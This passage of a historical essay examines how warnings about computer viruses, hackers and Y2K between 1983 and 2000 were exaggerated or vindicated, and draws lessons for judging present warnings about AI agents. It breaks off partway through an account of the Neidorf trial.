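# What past computer scares teach about warning of risks from AI agents

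## What counts as a warning, a panic and an AI agent

Between 1983 and 2000, the spread of personal computers and networks set off a series of public alarms, loudest in the United States. People feared viruses that would wipe their disks and teenagers who dialled into other people's machines. By the end of the 1990s, they feared that a fault in the way computers store dates would shut down banks and power plants at midnight on New Year's Eve. Each fear had some basis, though many of the numbers were inflated, and people did a lot of useful repair work. Since 2025, there have been warnings about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The older alarms help in judging the new ones because the dates have passed, the courts have ruled and researchers have had decades to count what happened.

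### The hazards of 1983 to 2000

A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs, or into the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts, so that it runs whenever someone opens the program or switches on the machine. A worm also copies itself, but it is a complete program that travels across a network without attaching itself to another program. "Hacker" first meant a skilled and playful programmer, but by the mid-1980s newspapers were using the word for someone who enters computers without permission, which is the relevant sense for the scares.

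The Year 2000 fault, or Y2K, arose because programmers had stored years as two digits to save space. A program working out the age of someone born in 1940 would compute 99 − 40 = 59 in 1999 and 00 − 40 = −40 a year later. The Spectator recalls that some systems might have gone back to 1900 and others to 1970, the year from which many computers counted. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, told Columbia Engineering that he noticed the missing digits in the late 1960s and thought nothing of it. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, describes the fault as very simple, present everywhere, and buried so deep in old programs that only the people who maintained them could find it. Outside commentators therefore had almost no basis for predicting its effects.

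The main episodes fall in this order:

- 1983: The film *WarGames* showed a teenager dialling into a military computer, and in the same summer the FBI tracked down the 414s, a group of young people from Milwaukee who had entered real ones.
- 1986: Brain, the first virus to spread widely among IBM-compatible personal computers, began to circulate on floppy disks from Lahore.
- 1988: Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that clogged machines across the early internet.
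- 1990: The US Secret Service and local police searched homes in more than a dozen cities in Operation Sundevil, a drive against hackers and card fraud.
- 1992: Antivirus companies and newspapers warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on 6 March.
- 1998: President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to push Y2K repairs through before the deadline.
- 2000: The date changed on 1 January with scattered minor faults and no disaster.

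### AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent gathers context, takes an action and observes the outcome. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the cycle repeats until the system reaches the goal or uses up its budget. For example, a user might ask an agent to book a dentist's appointment for next Tuesday. The agent opens the booking pages of several practices, finds the first one full, tries the second, fills in the form and puts the time in the user's calendar.

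The difference from a chatbot lies in that last step. A chatbot mostly does harm when a person acts on its output, whereas an agent can do harm directly, a contrast that Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, draw in their survey of 30 widely used products. Definitions of "agent" vary between fields, and the survey does not pick a winner. It admits a product only if it has four properties:

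- autonomy, meaning that it can take consequential decisions without constant input from the user;
- goal complexity, which in practice means at least three unaided uses of a tool and no need for step-by-step instructions;
- interaction with its surroundings, including the power to change things on a computer;
- generality, the capacity to cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

Thirteen of the 30 products were business tools for automating office work, twelve were chat applications with tools attached, and five worked mainly through a browser or a device's own screen. Staufer and colleagues add that words such as "pursue" and "choose" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention. The same caution applies to headlines in which an agent "decides" to do damage.

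In late 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six leading models on the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### Moral panic and threat inflation

People who think the old computer scares were overblown often call them moral panics, but the term has a narrower meaning than its everyday use suggests. The sociologist Cohen (1972), in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, developed it from the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, youth groups whose scuffles at seaside resorts in the 1960s drew heavy newspaper coverage. In his account, a condition, an episode or a group of people is "defined as a threat to societal values and interests", and the mass media present it in stereotyped form.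 Editors, bishops and politicians take a moral stand, accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions, and the authorities devise new ways of coping or, more often, fall back on old ones. The condition then disappears, fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. The episode may survive only in folklore, or it may lead to new laws.

*Moral Panics* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 2009), a textbook first published in 1994, uses five criteria to identify a moral panic. The first two are *concern* about some conduct or event and *hostility* towards the people held responsible, whom Cohen called folk devils. *Consensus* means broad, though not necessarily total, agreement that the threat is serious. *Disproportionality* means that the alarm exceeds the harm, and *volatility* means that it flares up suddenly and may die down as fast. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks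 this list omits two things that Cohen considered essential: the moral soul-searching that accompanies such episodes, and the conviction that the offence is a symptom of wider decay.

Disproportionality causes the most trouble, because someone has to judge what a proportionate reaction would have been. Some critics say the sociologist is only setting one view of the world against another. Cohen replies that many claims can be checked by ordinary means. In his hypothetical example, if about 200 people a year make false asylum claims, then talk of a country "flooded" with bogus applicants is out of proportion. He concedes that symbolism and moral offence cannot be reduced to such counts. Garland likewise separates the factual part of the dispute, which evidence can settle, from the moral part, which it mostly cannot. Sceptics can also be wrong. Garland cites Philip Jenkins, who has written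 several books on moral panics. Jenkins set out to show that the alarm over child pornography on the web was exaggerated, but concluded that the problem was serious and neglected.

Cohen says explicitly that a moral panic can be about a real danger. He does not count every scare as one, and excludes the alarm over "mad cow disease" because people argued about it mainly as a technical risk and only secondarily as wrongdoing. By that test, the fear of teenage hackers is a good candidate because it had a recognisable culprit who was young, odd and easy to denounce. Y2K is a poor one because people could complain about programmers but had hardly anyone to hate. Viruses fall somewhere in between, since they had authors but few people could name them. Alarm about AI agents would come closer to a moral panic if people became hostile to those who build or use the agents. Fear of malfunctioning software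 alone is more like Y2K.

Threat inflation is the better term when people exaggerate a danger without targeting a group. *Loving the Cyber Bomb* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) uses the definition given by the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, who describe it as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Legislators, contractors, journalists, academics and officials may each have their own reason to exaggerate a threat. But motive is hard to prove, and an honest expert can also overstate a risk. It is safer to apply the term to any account that makes a danger look larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, whatever the speaker intended.

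Brito and Watkins applied the idea to American warnings of catastrophic cyberattack, while granting that the underlying risks were "no doubt real and pressing". *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), rejects their conclusions as incorrect. Anyone who calls a warning "inflated" therefore has to argue for that judgement, just as they would if they called it a "panic".

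### Four questions to ask of a warning

A warning is a public claim that a harm may occur. It usually includes several smaller claims, and some of them can be right while others are wrong.

A virus warning has a real cause if the code exists and does what the warning describes. A warning about an AI agent has a real cause if the system took the harmful action and nobody staged or misread it.

When a warning gets the size of a threat wrong, the cause is often a misunderstanding of what a number measures. A commission on cybersecurity reported in 2008 that outsiders probed Defense Department computers "hundreds of thousands of times each day". Brito and Watkins point out that a probe is the equivalent of trying a doorknob, and that a count of probes is evidence of neither an attack nor a breach. The "time horizon" published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, is also easy to misread.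 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, commonly half the time. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in two hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the horizon had been doubling about every four months, so a reader who misunderstands the measure can badly misjudge what agents can do.

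Audiences also misjudge the size of a harm when they mistake a speaker's worst case for a forecast. Lin (2012) notes that many intelligence analysts feel obliged to describe the worst case so that policymakers know how bad the harm could be, although the worst case is rarely the most likely one.

It is usually hard to judge whether a warning's timing was right, because most speakers say only "soon" and can defend that for years. Y2K is unusual because it had a fixed deadline.

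Whether the proposed remedy helped is a separate question from how serious the danger was. A remedy can be useless against a real danger, or worth having even though the danger was smaller than the remedy's advocates believed.

A warning can be right in some respects and wrong in others, as an invented case shows. An engineer tells a town of 20,000 households that a corroding valve at the waterworks will burst before winter and cut off the whole town for a month, and that everyone should store bottled water. Inspectors find the corrosion, so she was right about the cause. But the valve serves only 900 households, and a crew could replace it in two days. It bursts three winters later. Bottled water gets those 900 households through the two days, but replacing the valve earlier would have made storing it unnecessary. Admirers who cite the corrosion and critics who cite the 19,100 unaffected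 households would both be telling the truth.

### When nothing happens

Warnings are hardest to judge when people acted on them and no disaster followed. A warning is a false alarm if no harm followed and none would have even if everyone had ignored it. Averted harm is harm that protective action prevented, and it leaves little visible trace, so the two cases look the same to an observer. Telling them apart requires knowing the counterfactual, the course events would have taken had nobody given the warning or acted on it, which nobody can observe directly.

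A lack of visible damage after thorough repairs is only weak evidence that a fault was harmless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that after repairs a dangerous fault would cause no visible damage nine times in ten, and a harmless one would almost never cause any. Seeing no damage then multiplies the odds that the fault was harmless by only about 1.1 (1/0.9). If nobody had made repairs, and a dangerous fault would have caused no visible damage only one time in ten, the same outcome would multiply those odds by about ten (1/0.1).

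That is why sceptics about Y2K point to what happened abroad. Meadows (2000) wrote in a January column that the self-congratulatory explanation lost all credibility as midnight passed through Asia and Russia. Crooked Timber's *The misallocation of scepticism* (2006) makes the same argument, using Moscow, Istanbul and Manila as examples. The reply in The Conversation is that software makers had sent their patches around the world, so other people's work protected those who did little themselves. If so, systems in those places had been partly repaired, and the lack of trouble there shifts the odds by less than a factor of ten.

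Koskinen told Congress, as Newsday recalls, that he knew of no one working on Y2K who doubted that they had avoided a major risk. Those people had seen the faulty code, but they also had a stake in the answer, so their testimony does not settle the question. Evidence from before the deadline is better because it does not depend on what happened afterwards. An IT worker named Weitz told IT Brew (2025) that he copied live code into a test environment, moved the clock forward and sent whatever broke to developers for repair. A program that failed such a test had a real fault, though the failure alone does not show how much damage the fault would have done in live use.

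Other evidence has similar limits. Counts of infected computers can test a claim about the size of an outbreak only if someone knows how many machines were examined and how they were chosen. Court records show what prosecutors could prove about particular hackers and what damage figures held up when challenged, but they leave out intruders who were never caught. Comparisons between countries, or between firms that prepared and firms that waited, are the best guide to whether a remedy helped, because they come closest to showing what would have happened without it. Studies of newspapers and speeches can establish who said what, how often and in what tone, but not whether the danger was real. Surveys and experiments can measure audience reactions, especially a source's credibility, meaning the audience's willingness to believe and act on its next warning. For incidents involving AI agents,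 the most useful evidence is often technical, such as logs and indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intrusion that other organisations can use to check whether the same thing happened to them.

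## Counts of infected computers, 1988 to 1992

Many of the figures from the virus and worm alarms of 1988 to 1992 are still quoted. Nobody kept a register of infected machines, so the figures came from guesses, telephone calls and a long-running study at IBM, and their reliability varies widely.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris's worm appeared on the evening of Wednesday 2 November 1988. According to *Computer Security* (1989), a General Accounting Office (GAO) report to Congress, the first sightings came at 9 p.m. on the American east coast, and thousands of machines had the worm by early morning. It ran on VAX and Sun-3 computers that used the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, and it spread in four ways. It used a "debug" feature in the mail program sendmail to send a copy of itself to another machine and run it there. It exploited a flaw in fingerd, a program that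 gave out users' names and telephone extensions. It also guessed passwords, and it moved easily between machines whose managers had set them to accept connections from each other without a password.

The worm destroyed no files and revealed no passwords. It kept copying itself, and the copies took up so much processing time and storage that machines slowed badly. Programmers at Berkeley had posted repairs by late Thursday, and most sites were clear by Friday evening.

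The press soon settled on 6,000 infected computers, or 10% of the internet. GAO found no official count, because no organisation had the job of making one. It traced the figure to a reported estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Someone had then applied that percentage to the whole network, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. The programmer Graham (2005), in *The Submarine*, says he was there when the number "was cooked up". He recalls someone guessing that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm might have infected 10% of them. The two accounts disagree about whether the 10% began as a local estimate or a guess, but neither involves a survey of machines beyond MIT. A proper count was impossible later because, as Graham points out, people cured the infection by rebooting,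 which erased the traces.

A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the internet put the number lower, at 1,000 to 3,000 computers, which would be roughly 2% to 5% of the network. GAO included that range in the body of its report, but its executive summary gives only "up to 6,000", qualified by "reportedly". Later retellings omit that qualifier too. Toohey (2025), in *The Morris worm infected 10% of the Internet in 1988*, states both the 10% and the 6,000 machines as fact.

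Estimates of the cost varied even more. The Harvard researcher put it between $100,000 and $10 million. John McAfee, who ran an antivirus company and spoke for the Computer Virus Industry Association, put it at $96 million. Virus Bulletin, a trade journal, reported that a Cornell commission of inquiry had dismissed his report as "grossly exaggerated and self-serving". The journal added that most knowledgeable observers accepted an estimate of $200,000 from Gene Spafford of Purdue University.

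That figure also looks doubtful. GAO obtained loss estimates from two government laboratories, $72,500 from NASA's Ames Research Center and $100,000 from Lawrence Livermore, mostly for staff time. Their total of $172,500 is above the bottom of the Harvard range and only $27,500 below the top of it, which would have to cover Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and everyone else. Unless the two laboratories overstated their losses, the Harvard estimate was too low. McAfee's estimate was almost certainly much too high, since it comes to $16,000 a machine even if the worm infected 6,000 machines.

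The worm's most useful consequence, the creation of emergency response centres, did not depend on any of these numbers. Users who spotted the worm did not know whom to tell. Many sites disconnected themselves, which kept the worm out but also cut them off from news of repairs. Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting advice and had no Unix expert on site to judge which fix was reliable. After a meeting on 8 November, network sponsors, managers and users called for a central place to report problems and hand out solutions. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, quickly set up the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University, and other agencies created similar centres.

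Experts told GAO that a slightly different worm could have erased files, or stayed hidden for weeks while altering them. The episode was therefore a near miss, and the case for CERT would have been about as strong with 1,000 infected machines as with 6,000. The episode also exposed slow repairs, which a count of victims does not measure. More than a month later, several software makers had reportedly still not supplied repairs for the two program flaws. In separate later break-ins, intruders used another known flaw. In one case the maker had not issued a fix, and in the other the site had not installed the fix.

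### Datacrime, October 1989

The next big alarm was over a virus called Datacrime. Kaspersky, an antivirus company, records in its online encyclopedia that Fred Vogel gave the first warning of it from the Netherlands in March 1989. Few machines had it. Americans called it the Columbus Day virus, because many of them speculated that Norwegian terrorists had written it to punish the United States for honouring Columbus over Eric the Red. *Information about Columbus Day (Datacrime) Virus Affecting IBM PCs and PC Compatibles* (1989), from the US Energy Department's incident team, CIAC, gave a more sober description. The virus copied itself from one program to another, and between 13 October and the end of the year it could wipe out the instructions that a PC needs to find anything on its hard disk. Dutch police sold a detection program for a dollar, and IBM took more than 1,700 calls on a hotline.

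Very little happened on Friday the 13th. By mid-morning, Ross Greenberg, who wrote antivirus software in New York, had received seven virus reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Virus Surfaces, but It’s Low-Grade Fever*. Only one concerned Datacrime. It came from Columbia University, whose spokeswoman said the computer centre had checked widely and found nothing. The other six concerned an older virus, known as PLO or Jerusalem, which erased programs every Friday the 13th. Greenberg had said beforehand that the older virus was far more widespread than Datacrime and would cause more trouble.

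The Royal National Institute for the Blind in London probably suffered the worst loss of the day. It lost program files, and a member of staff told the BBC that "months and months of work" had gone. The cause was apparently an already known virus, not Datacrime, the virus in the headlines. A count of Datacrime infections would leave this case out, although anyone who made backup copies because of the publicity would have had some protection against both viruses.

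Security experts could not decide whether precautions had prevented the damage or the virus had always been rare. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Friday the 13th’ Electronic Virus Fails to Cause Dreaded Havoc* (1989) describes two sites that prepared differently. A Hughes Aircraft plant with about 4,000 PCs gave hundreds of users a detection program and urged them to make backups. The University of California at Irvine, with several thousand PC users, took what one of its managers called "a very laid-back approach". Neither had any trouble, which fits the view that the virus was rare, though these are only two sites. McAfee's comments also fit that view. He called the virus "a dud" and said people had blown it "way out of proportion".

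### Michelangelo: how a range became five million

The Michelangelo virus lived in the part of a disk that a PC reads when it starts, and it travelled on floppy disks. If someone switched on an infected PC on 6 March of any year, it overwrote parts of the hard disk with random data. Cluley (2012), in *Memories of the Michelangelo virus*, credits its discovery to the Australian researcher Roger Riordan in February 1991. For a year hardly anyone outside the antivirus business took notice. Rosenberger (1992), in *Michelangelo fiasco*, compiled a record of what the newswires and broadcasters then did with it, within days of the event:

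- 28 January 1992: Newswires reported that Leading Edge, a computer maker, had shipped up to 500 PCs with the virus on them.
- 29 January: A United Press International story spoke of "hundreds of thousands" of computers at risk. In the same story McAfee mentioned about 6,000 infection reports in the previous year, each from a site that might have one infected machine or 100.
- 11 February: Reuters carried an estimate from McAfee of five million infected PCs worldwide.
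- 17 February: The Washington Post questioned the large estimates. Martin Tibor, a data-recovery consultant who had been telephoning reporters, admitted to the paper that he had partly hoped to attract business. He had gained one client.
- 21 February: Tori Case of Central Point Software, a competitor of McAfee's, also said that as many as five million computers might suffer.
- 2 March: McAfee told the *Today* show that "over a million" systems had the virus. On the same day the Associated Press (AP) put the number at an estimated five million.
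- 3 March: Klaus Brunnstein of Hamburg University estimated that the virus was on 15% of PCs in Germany, and gave figures of 30% for Britain and 25% for the United States.
- 4 March: After angry calls from virus experts, AP began to report on the fear itself. Peter Tippett, who ran an antivirus firm, told it that people were likelier to spill coffee on their keyboards than to get the virus.

McAfee's own evidence from January could not support an estimate of five million. If all 6,000 reports had concerned Michelangelo, and every site had 100 infected machines, the total would have been 600,000. He told Smith, in *The Little Virus That Didn't*, an *American Journalism Review* article, that the projection came from a study in which the virus had infected 15% of the computers at 600 sites. The United States had more than 35 million computers, and 15% of 35 million is 5.25 million, which may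 be how he reached the figure. That calculation would be valid only if the 600 sites were typical, and sites that contact an antivirus company because they suspect a virus are not typical.

He also told Smith that the press had misreported him. "I said, '50,000 to 5 million, take your pick,' and they did." His complaint has some merit, because news reports around the world gave the upper figure alone, and an AP editor, Rick Gladstone, conceded that using it so prominently had been "our big oversight". But McAfee had given a single number himself on *Today*. Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us* (2012) places his range of 50,000 to five million a couple of days after that broadcast, three weeks after the Reuters story, so it is unclear whether reporters had heard the lower figure from the start. In any case, when the top of a range is a hundred times the bottom and nobody indicates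 which part is likeliest, people are left to choose a figure themselves. Popular histories have since dropped the lower figure. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 6th* mentions only "as many as 5 million" computers at risk.

Software companies responded with both free help and salesmanship. Microcom gave away a program that removed Michelangelo and detected 668 other viruses. Symantec's free program looked only for Michelangelo, and the company bought a full-page advertisement about the virus in the trade paper *Computerworld*. The retailer Egghead sold a "Michelangelo Edition" of Norton AntiVirus for $4.99. Intel found the virus in 839 packages of its own network software and offered the recipients a $995 protection program for free. McAfee said the scare had cost him money in the short term because so many callers had not paid for his software. Vice notes that his company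 raised $42 million later that year by selling shares to the public.

On Friday 6 March, reporters waited outside McAfee's offices for news of a disaster. AP reported scattered outbreaks of the Michelangelo virus and "no widespread damage". AT&T, which had about 250,000 PCs, lost data on two of them, and Boston University had three cases among 2,000 machines. An infection rate of 15% would have meant 37,500 infected PCs at AT&T. Some early reports of damage were wrong. A power cut shut down 1,200 cash machines in New York, and customers blamed the virus. A Philadelphia newspaper reported 2,400 infections at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, where about 400 machines had a virus of any kind and few of those had Michelangelo.

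Later accounts put the number of machines hit that day at between 5,000 and 20,000. The best-documented figure in that range is McAfee's estimate of 10,000. He told Smith that he had counted the calls he received from victims and guessed that 5% of all victims had called him, which implies about 500 calls. Had he guessed 10%, the total would have been 5,000, and with 2.5% it would have been 20,000, so the uncertainty in that one guess could cover the whole range. AP and *USA Today* searched for themselves and counted only a few thousand machines, including the 2,400 that did not exist. The true figure could easily be below 5,000.

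### Did the publicity prevent the damage?

The forecasts were of machines that carried the virus, while the later figures are of machines that lost data, so the gap between them does not directly show how wrong the forecasts were. The highest forecast, five million, was 250 to 1,000 times the number of machines that lost data, and the lowest, 50,000, was 2.5 to 10 times that number. An infected PC would not have lost data if its owner removed the virus in time, left the PC switched off or changed the date on its clock. McAfee said on the day itself that precautions partly explained the low damage. California's computer information manager, Joe Pujals, agreed, and a *USA Today* reporter, John Schneidawind, went further, saying that "everyone's PC would have crashed" without the coverage.

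One test is to ask how many owners would have had to act in time for each forecast to have been correct.

| PCs infected, by forecast | Ratio if 20,000 were hit | Ratio if 5,000 were hit | Share of infected PCs that owners must have saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 99.6% to 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 200 | 98% to 99.5% |
| 50,000 | 2.5 | 10 | 60% to 90% |

The bottom row is believable. Millions of people had heard the warning, free tools were easy to get, and most owners of infected PCs may well have dealt with them. For the top row to be right, owners all over the world, including those who never read a newspaper, must have missed no more than four in every thousand infected PCs. Symantec said that more than 250,000 users had obtained its free program. Even if every copy had cleaned an infected PC, that would be only about 5% of five million. This is a rough check, since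 users had other programs and could pass copies on, but 5% is far below the 99.6% that the top row requires.

The viruses people found when they checked their PCs are a better test of how far Michelangelo had spread. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes an IBM study that had recorded virus incidents for six years among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly at large companies. In the two weeks before 6 March 1992, reports of viruses rose to unprecedented levels. If Michelangelo had been on millions of machines, it should have turned up everywhere in those weeks, but people found another virus, Stoned, about three times as often. By that proportion, if five million PCs had carried Michelangelo, some 15 million would have carried Stoned, and nobody was suggesting a number like that. The IBM researchers estimated from their data that about as many hard disks would fail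 from ordinary faults on 6 March as would lose data to Michelangelo.

The publicity led people to clean their machines, though mostly of viruses other than the one in the news. White and colleagues found that reports of infections temporarily dropped below their earlier level in the following months, partly because people had caught infections early and partly because they had checked PCs that might otherwise have stayed infected for a long time. The researchers still didn't think the publicity was worth it, because individuals and businesses had spent "vast sums of money and time" on a threat much smaller than they had been led to expect. Charles Rutstein of the National Computer Security Association, who says he had told reporters to expect at most 10,000 infected computers, was more lenient. His standard would make it hard to call any exaggeration excessive, since he wrote to one of McAfee's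 employees that the hype would be justified if it had saved one critical machine, at a hospital for example.

### What a sound estimate needed

*How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, by Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM, explains how to count viruses properly. It was written for a conference in New York on 12 and 13 March 1992, a week after the Michelangelo scare. The method starts with a fixed population of PCs whose users run antivirus software, know what a virus is and report what they find to a central office. Each time a virus gets in from outside, the office logs one incident, with the place, the date, the name of the virus and the number of machines it reached. This gives an infection rate for a known number of PCs over a known period. In the last quarter of 1991, about 0.1% of the PCs in the sample became infected from an outside source, counting all viruses together, and the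 rate was rising from a very low level.

Kephart and White distinguished the number of incidents from the number of infected machines, which other surveys had mixed up. The market research firm Dataquest had asked organisations responsible for about 600,000 PCs whether they had found a virus. 63% of the organisations had, and large organisations nearly always find one. The *New York Times* reported that 63% of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus. Kephart and White thought that mistakes of this kind made the problem look about 1,000 times worse than it was.

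Readers can learn almost nothing from the percentage of organisations that met a virus unless they know how big the organisations were. Dataquest found that 26% of organisations met a virus in 1990, which Kephart and White converted to 0.42 incidents per 1,000 PCs. If incidents strike PCs independently at that rate, an organisation with N machines has a probability of 1 − e^(−0.00042N) of at least one incident in the year. That is 4.1% for 100 PCs, 34.3% for 1,000 and 98.5% for 10,000, although the danger to each machine is the same in all three cases.

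Kephart and White also tested the popular claim that viruses were multiplying exponentially. Tippett had predicted that every virus would spread exponentially until it reached about a fifth of all computers. An exponential curve fitted to IBM's figures for the first three quarters of 1990 had a doubling time of 4.7 months. It predicted a ninefold increase in incidents by the end of 1991, but the actual increase was two-and-a-half-fold. A straight line would have predicted the increase considerably better. The doubling time, which is constant in exponential growth, had also lengthened from 1.8 months in an earlier survey to 12 months in the 1991 data.

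IBM acknowledged that its sample consisted of well-run companies and that their figures might not apply to universities or homes, where an infected PC could also stay infected for months and pass the virus on. Multiplying 0.1% by the number of PCs in the world therefore does not give the number with a virus. Kephart and White's follow-up, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), restricts its finding of a "surprisingly small" infected fraction to well-protected businesses. The comparison between Stoned and Michelangelo is less affected by this problem, because both spread in much the same way and poor protection would have helped them both.

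Few others in the field were as careful. In *The Real Virus Problem*, the British virus analyst Bates (1993) complained that antivirus marketing had obscured the true extent of the problem with "pseudo-scientific projections", and he surveyed British programmers without help from vendors. Antivirus vendors had an obvious interest in reporting large numbers, though IBM's researchers published small numbers even though IBM sold antivirus software too.

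Inside the monitored companies, antivirus software and central reporting had helped to cut the average incident from 3.4 PCs to 1.6. But White and colleagues, who had an antivirus product of their own, found that such software had little to do with which viruses rose or declined in the world at large. Jerusalem, the virus that erased programs on Friday the 13th, nearly died out after 1991 because Microsoft's Windows often would not start on a PC that had it, so users had to remove it whether or not they knew it was there. Stoned declined as PC makers switched to a smaller size of floppy disk. Someone who saw only the falling counts could easily have credited the warnings for the decline.

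### What the counts leave out, and what came later

An infection count gives the same weight to a PC on which Stoned displayed a silly message as to one at the institute for the blind where months of work disappeared. It also doesn't measure how bad an event could have been, which was the main lesson of the Morris worm. Even an accurate count reveals little about how one warning affects the next. Alan Solomon, a British antivirus developer, judged in *1992 Michelangelo* that the hype had damaged experts' credibility more than it had raised public awareness. Smith worried that embarrassed journalists would ignore more common and destructive viruses in future.

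The general warning that self-copying programs would one day do serious damage on a large scale turned out to be right. In 1995 White and colleagues still wrote that "prophets of doom in this field have poor track records", and that remained true for viruses on floppy disks. A well-prepared organisation had about one incident a quarter for every 1,000 PCs, a rate that had hardly changed for years. But White and colleagues identified the growth of the internet as the trend that could make things substantially worse. They noted that large network outbreaks had so far ended within days, but that future ones might last longer.

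Within a few years, e-mail had changed how viruses spread. Survey figures collected by Stanford show a large jump in infections per 1,000 PCs between 1998 and 1999. A history of viruses from Stanford (2000) lists Happy99, Melissa and LoveLetter as e-mail viruses that caused widespread damage to companies and individuals. LoveLetter, better known as ILOVEYOU, arrived in 2000 as a message that usually seemed to come from someone the recipient knew. As GAO's *Information Security* explains, opening the attachment sent the virus to everyone in the recipient's address book. Anyone who deleted the message without running the attachment was safe. A detection program bought for Michelangelo in 1992 would not have helped, because it could not recognise a virus written years later.

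## Court records and laws from the hacker scare

The alarm over teenage intruders led to trials, congressional hearings and new laws. As a result, some of the people who had estimated the cost of hacking had to defend their figures under oath, unlike those who had guessed at virus numbers.

### *WarGames*, the 414s and the first federal law

In *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager uses a home computer and a modem, which sends data over a telephone line, to dial numbers until a military computer answers. He mistakes its war simulation for a game and nearly sets off a nuclear attack. President Reagan watched the film that month and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether someone could really break into the country's most sensitive computers. According to The New York Times' *WarGames and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016), Vessey told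 him a week later that "the problem is much worse than you think".

Few viewers could compare the film with their own experience. The media historian Stephanie Schulte, quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (2016), points out that many households had bought computers by then but few had modems. Most Americans therefore learned about the internet from films and news reports before they used it.

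Real intruders made the news within weeks. The 414s, a group named after Milwaukee's telephone area code, had entered computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, and at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, according to a post on the Network Neutrality Squad mailing list. They got in mostly through accounts that still had their factory-set passwords. At the cancer centre they deleted billing records to hide their tracks, at a cost of about $1,500. Two of them later pleaded guilty to making harassing telephone calls, because no federal statute dealt with breaking into computers.

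In September 1983 a House subcommittee watched a clip from *WarGames* and heard testimony from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s. A House report on the bill that became law in 1984 cited the film as a realistic picture of what a personal computer could do by automatic dialling. Legislators also screened it while working on the 1986 law, according to Hack Curio's *Hacker Depictions*. But the campaign for a federal law began before the film. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) records a hearing on a computer crime bill held on 23 September 1982, eight months before the film opened. *WarGames* gave supporters of such bills a vivid example and probably some urgency.

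The law Congress passed in 1984 was narrow. It covered people who entered computers to obtain national security secrets or financial records, and people who tampered with government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 extended it to computer fraud, damage to other people's data and trafficking in passwords.

### What "without authorization" covers

Both laws depended on whether someone had used a computer "without authorization", a phrase Congress never defined. The 1986 Act also used "exceeds authorized access", which it defined as using permitted access to obtain or alter information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter".

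These words clearly cover a stranger with a stolen password. It is less clear whether they cover a clerk who uses a valid password to look up a neighbour's file out of curiosity, or someone who gives a false age on a website whose terms of use forbid it. If authorization depends on an employer's rules or a website's terms of use, the employer or website can make ordinary behaviour a federal crime by changing them.

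The problem arose in the first jury trial under the 1986 Act. Robert Tappan Morris, who released the 1988 worm, had legitimate accounts on several of the networked computers, and his lawyers argued that he had at most exceeded his access. The appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991, partly because he had used the mail program and the user directory in ways unrelated to their intended function. Prosecutors had to prove that he meant to get into the machines, but not that he meant to cause damage. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

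Congress then widened the Act without settling what its central phrase meant. The 1986 version mostly covered computers belonging to the government and financial institutions, and crimes that used computers in more than one state. A 1994 amendment let victims sue, and a 1996 amendment extended protection to any computer used in interstate commerce, which soon meant almost any computer connected to the internet.

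### Operation Sundevil and the Neidorf trial

In May 1990 about 150 Secret Service agents carried out 27 search warrants in Operation Sundevil and seized 40 computer systems. Dorothy Denning, a computer security specialist, gives these figures in a debate published in Communications of the ACM (Denning, Parker and colleagues, 1991). She adds that the wider two-year investigation seized some 23,000 disks and, in one case, a telephone answering machine. Investigators estimated that the crimes had cost companies millions of dollars, but few convictions followed, so the estimate went largely untested.

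A separate investigation, run from Chicago, produced a much better test. It concerned Craig Neidorf, a 20-year-old University of Missouri student who edited *Phrack*, an electronic newsletter about telephone systems and hacking. In 1988 Robert Riggs, a member of the hacking group Legion of Doom, copied a text file from a computer at BellSouth, a regional telephone company. The file described the administration of Enhanced 911, which shows emergency operators where a call is coming from. Neidorf cut the file by more than half, removed names and telephone numbers, and published the rest in February 1989.

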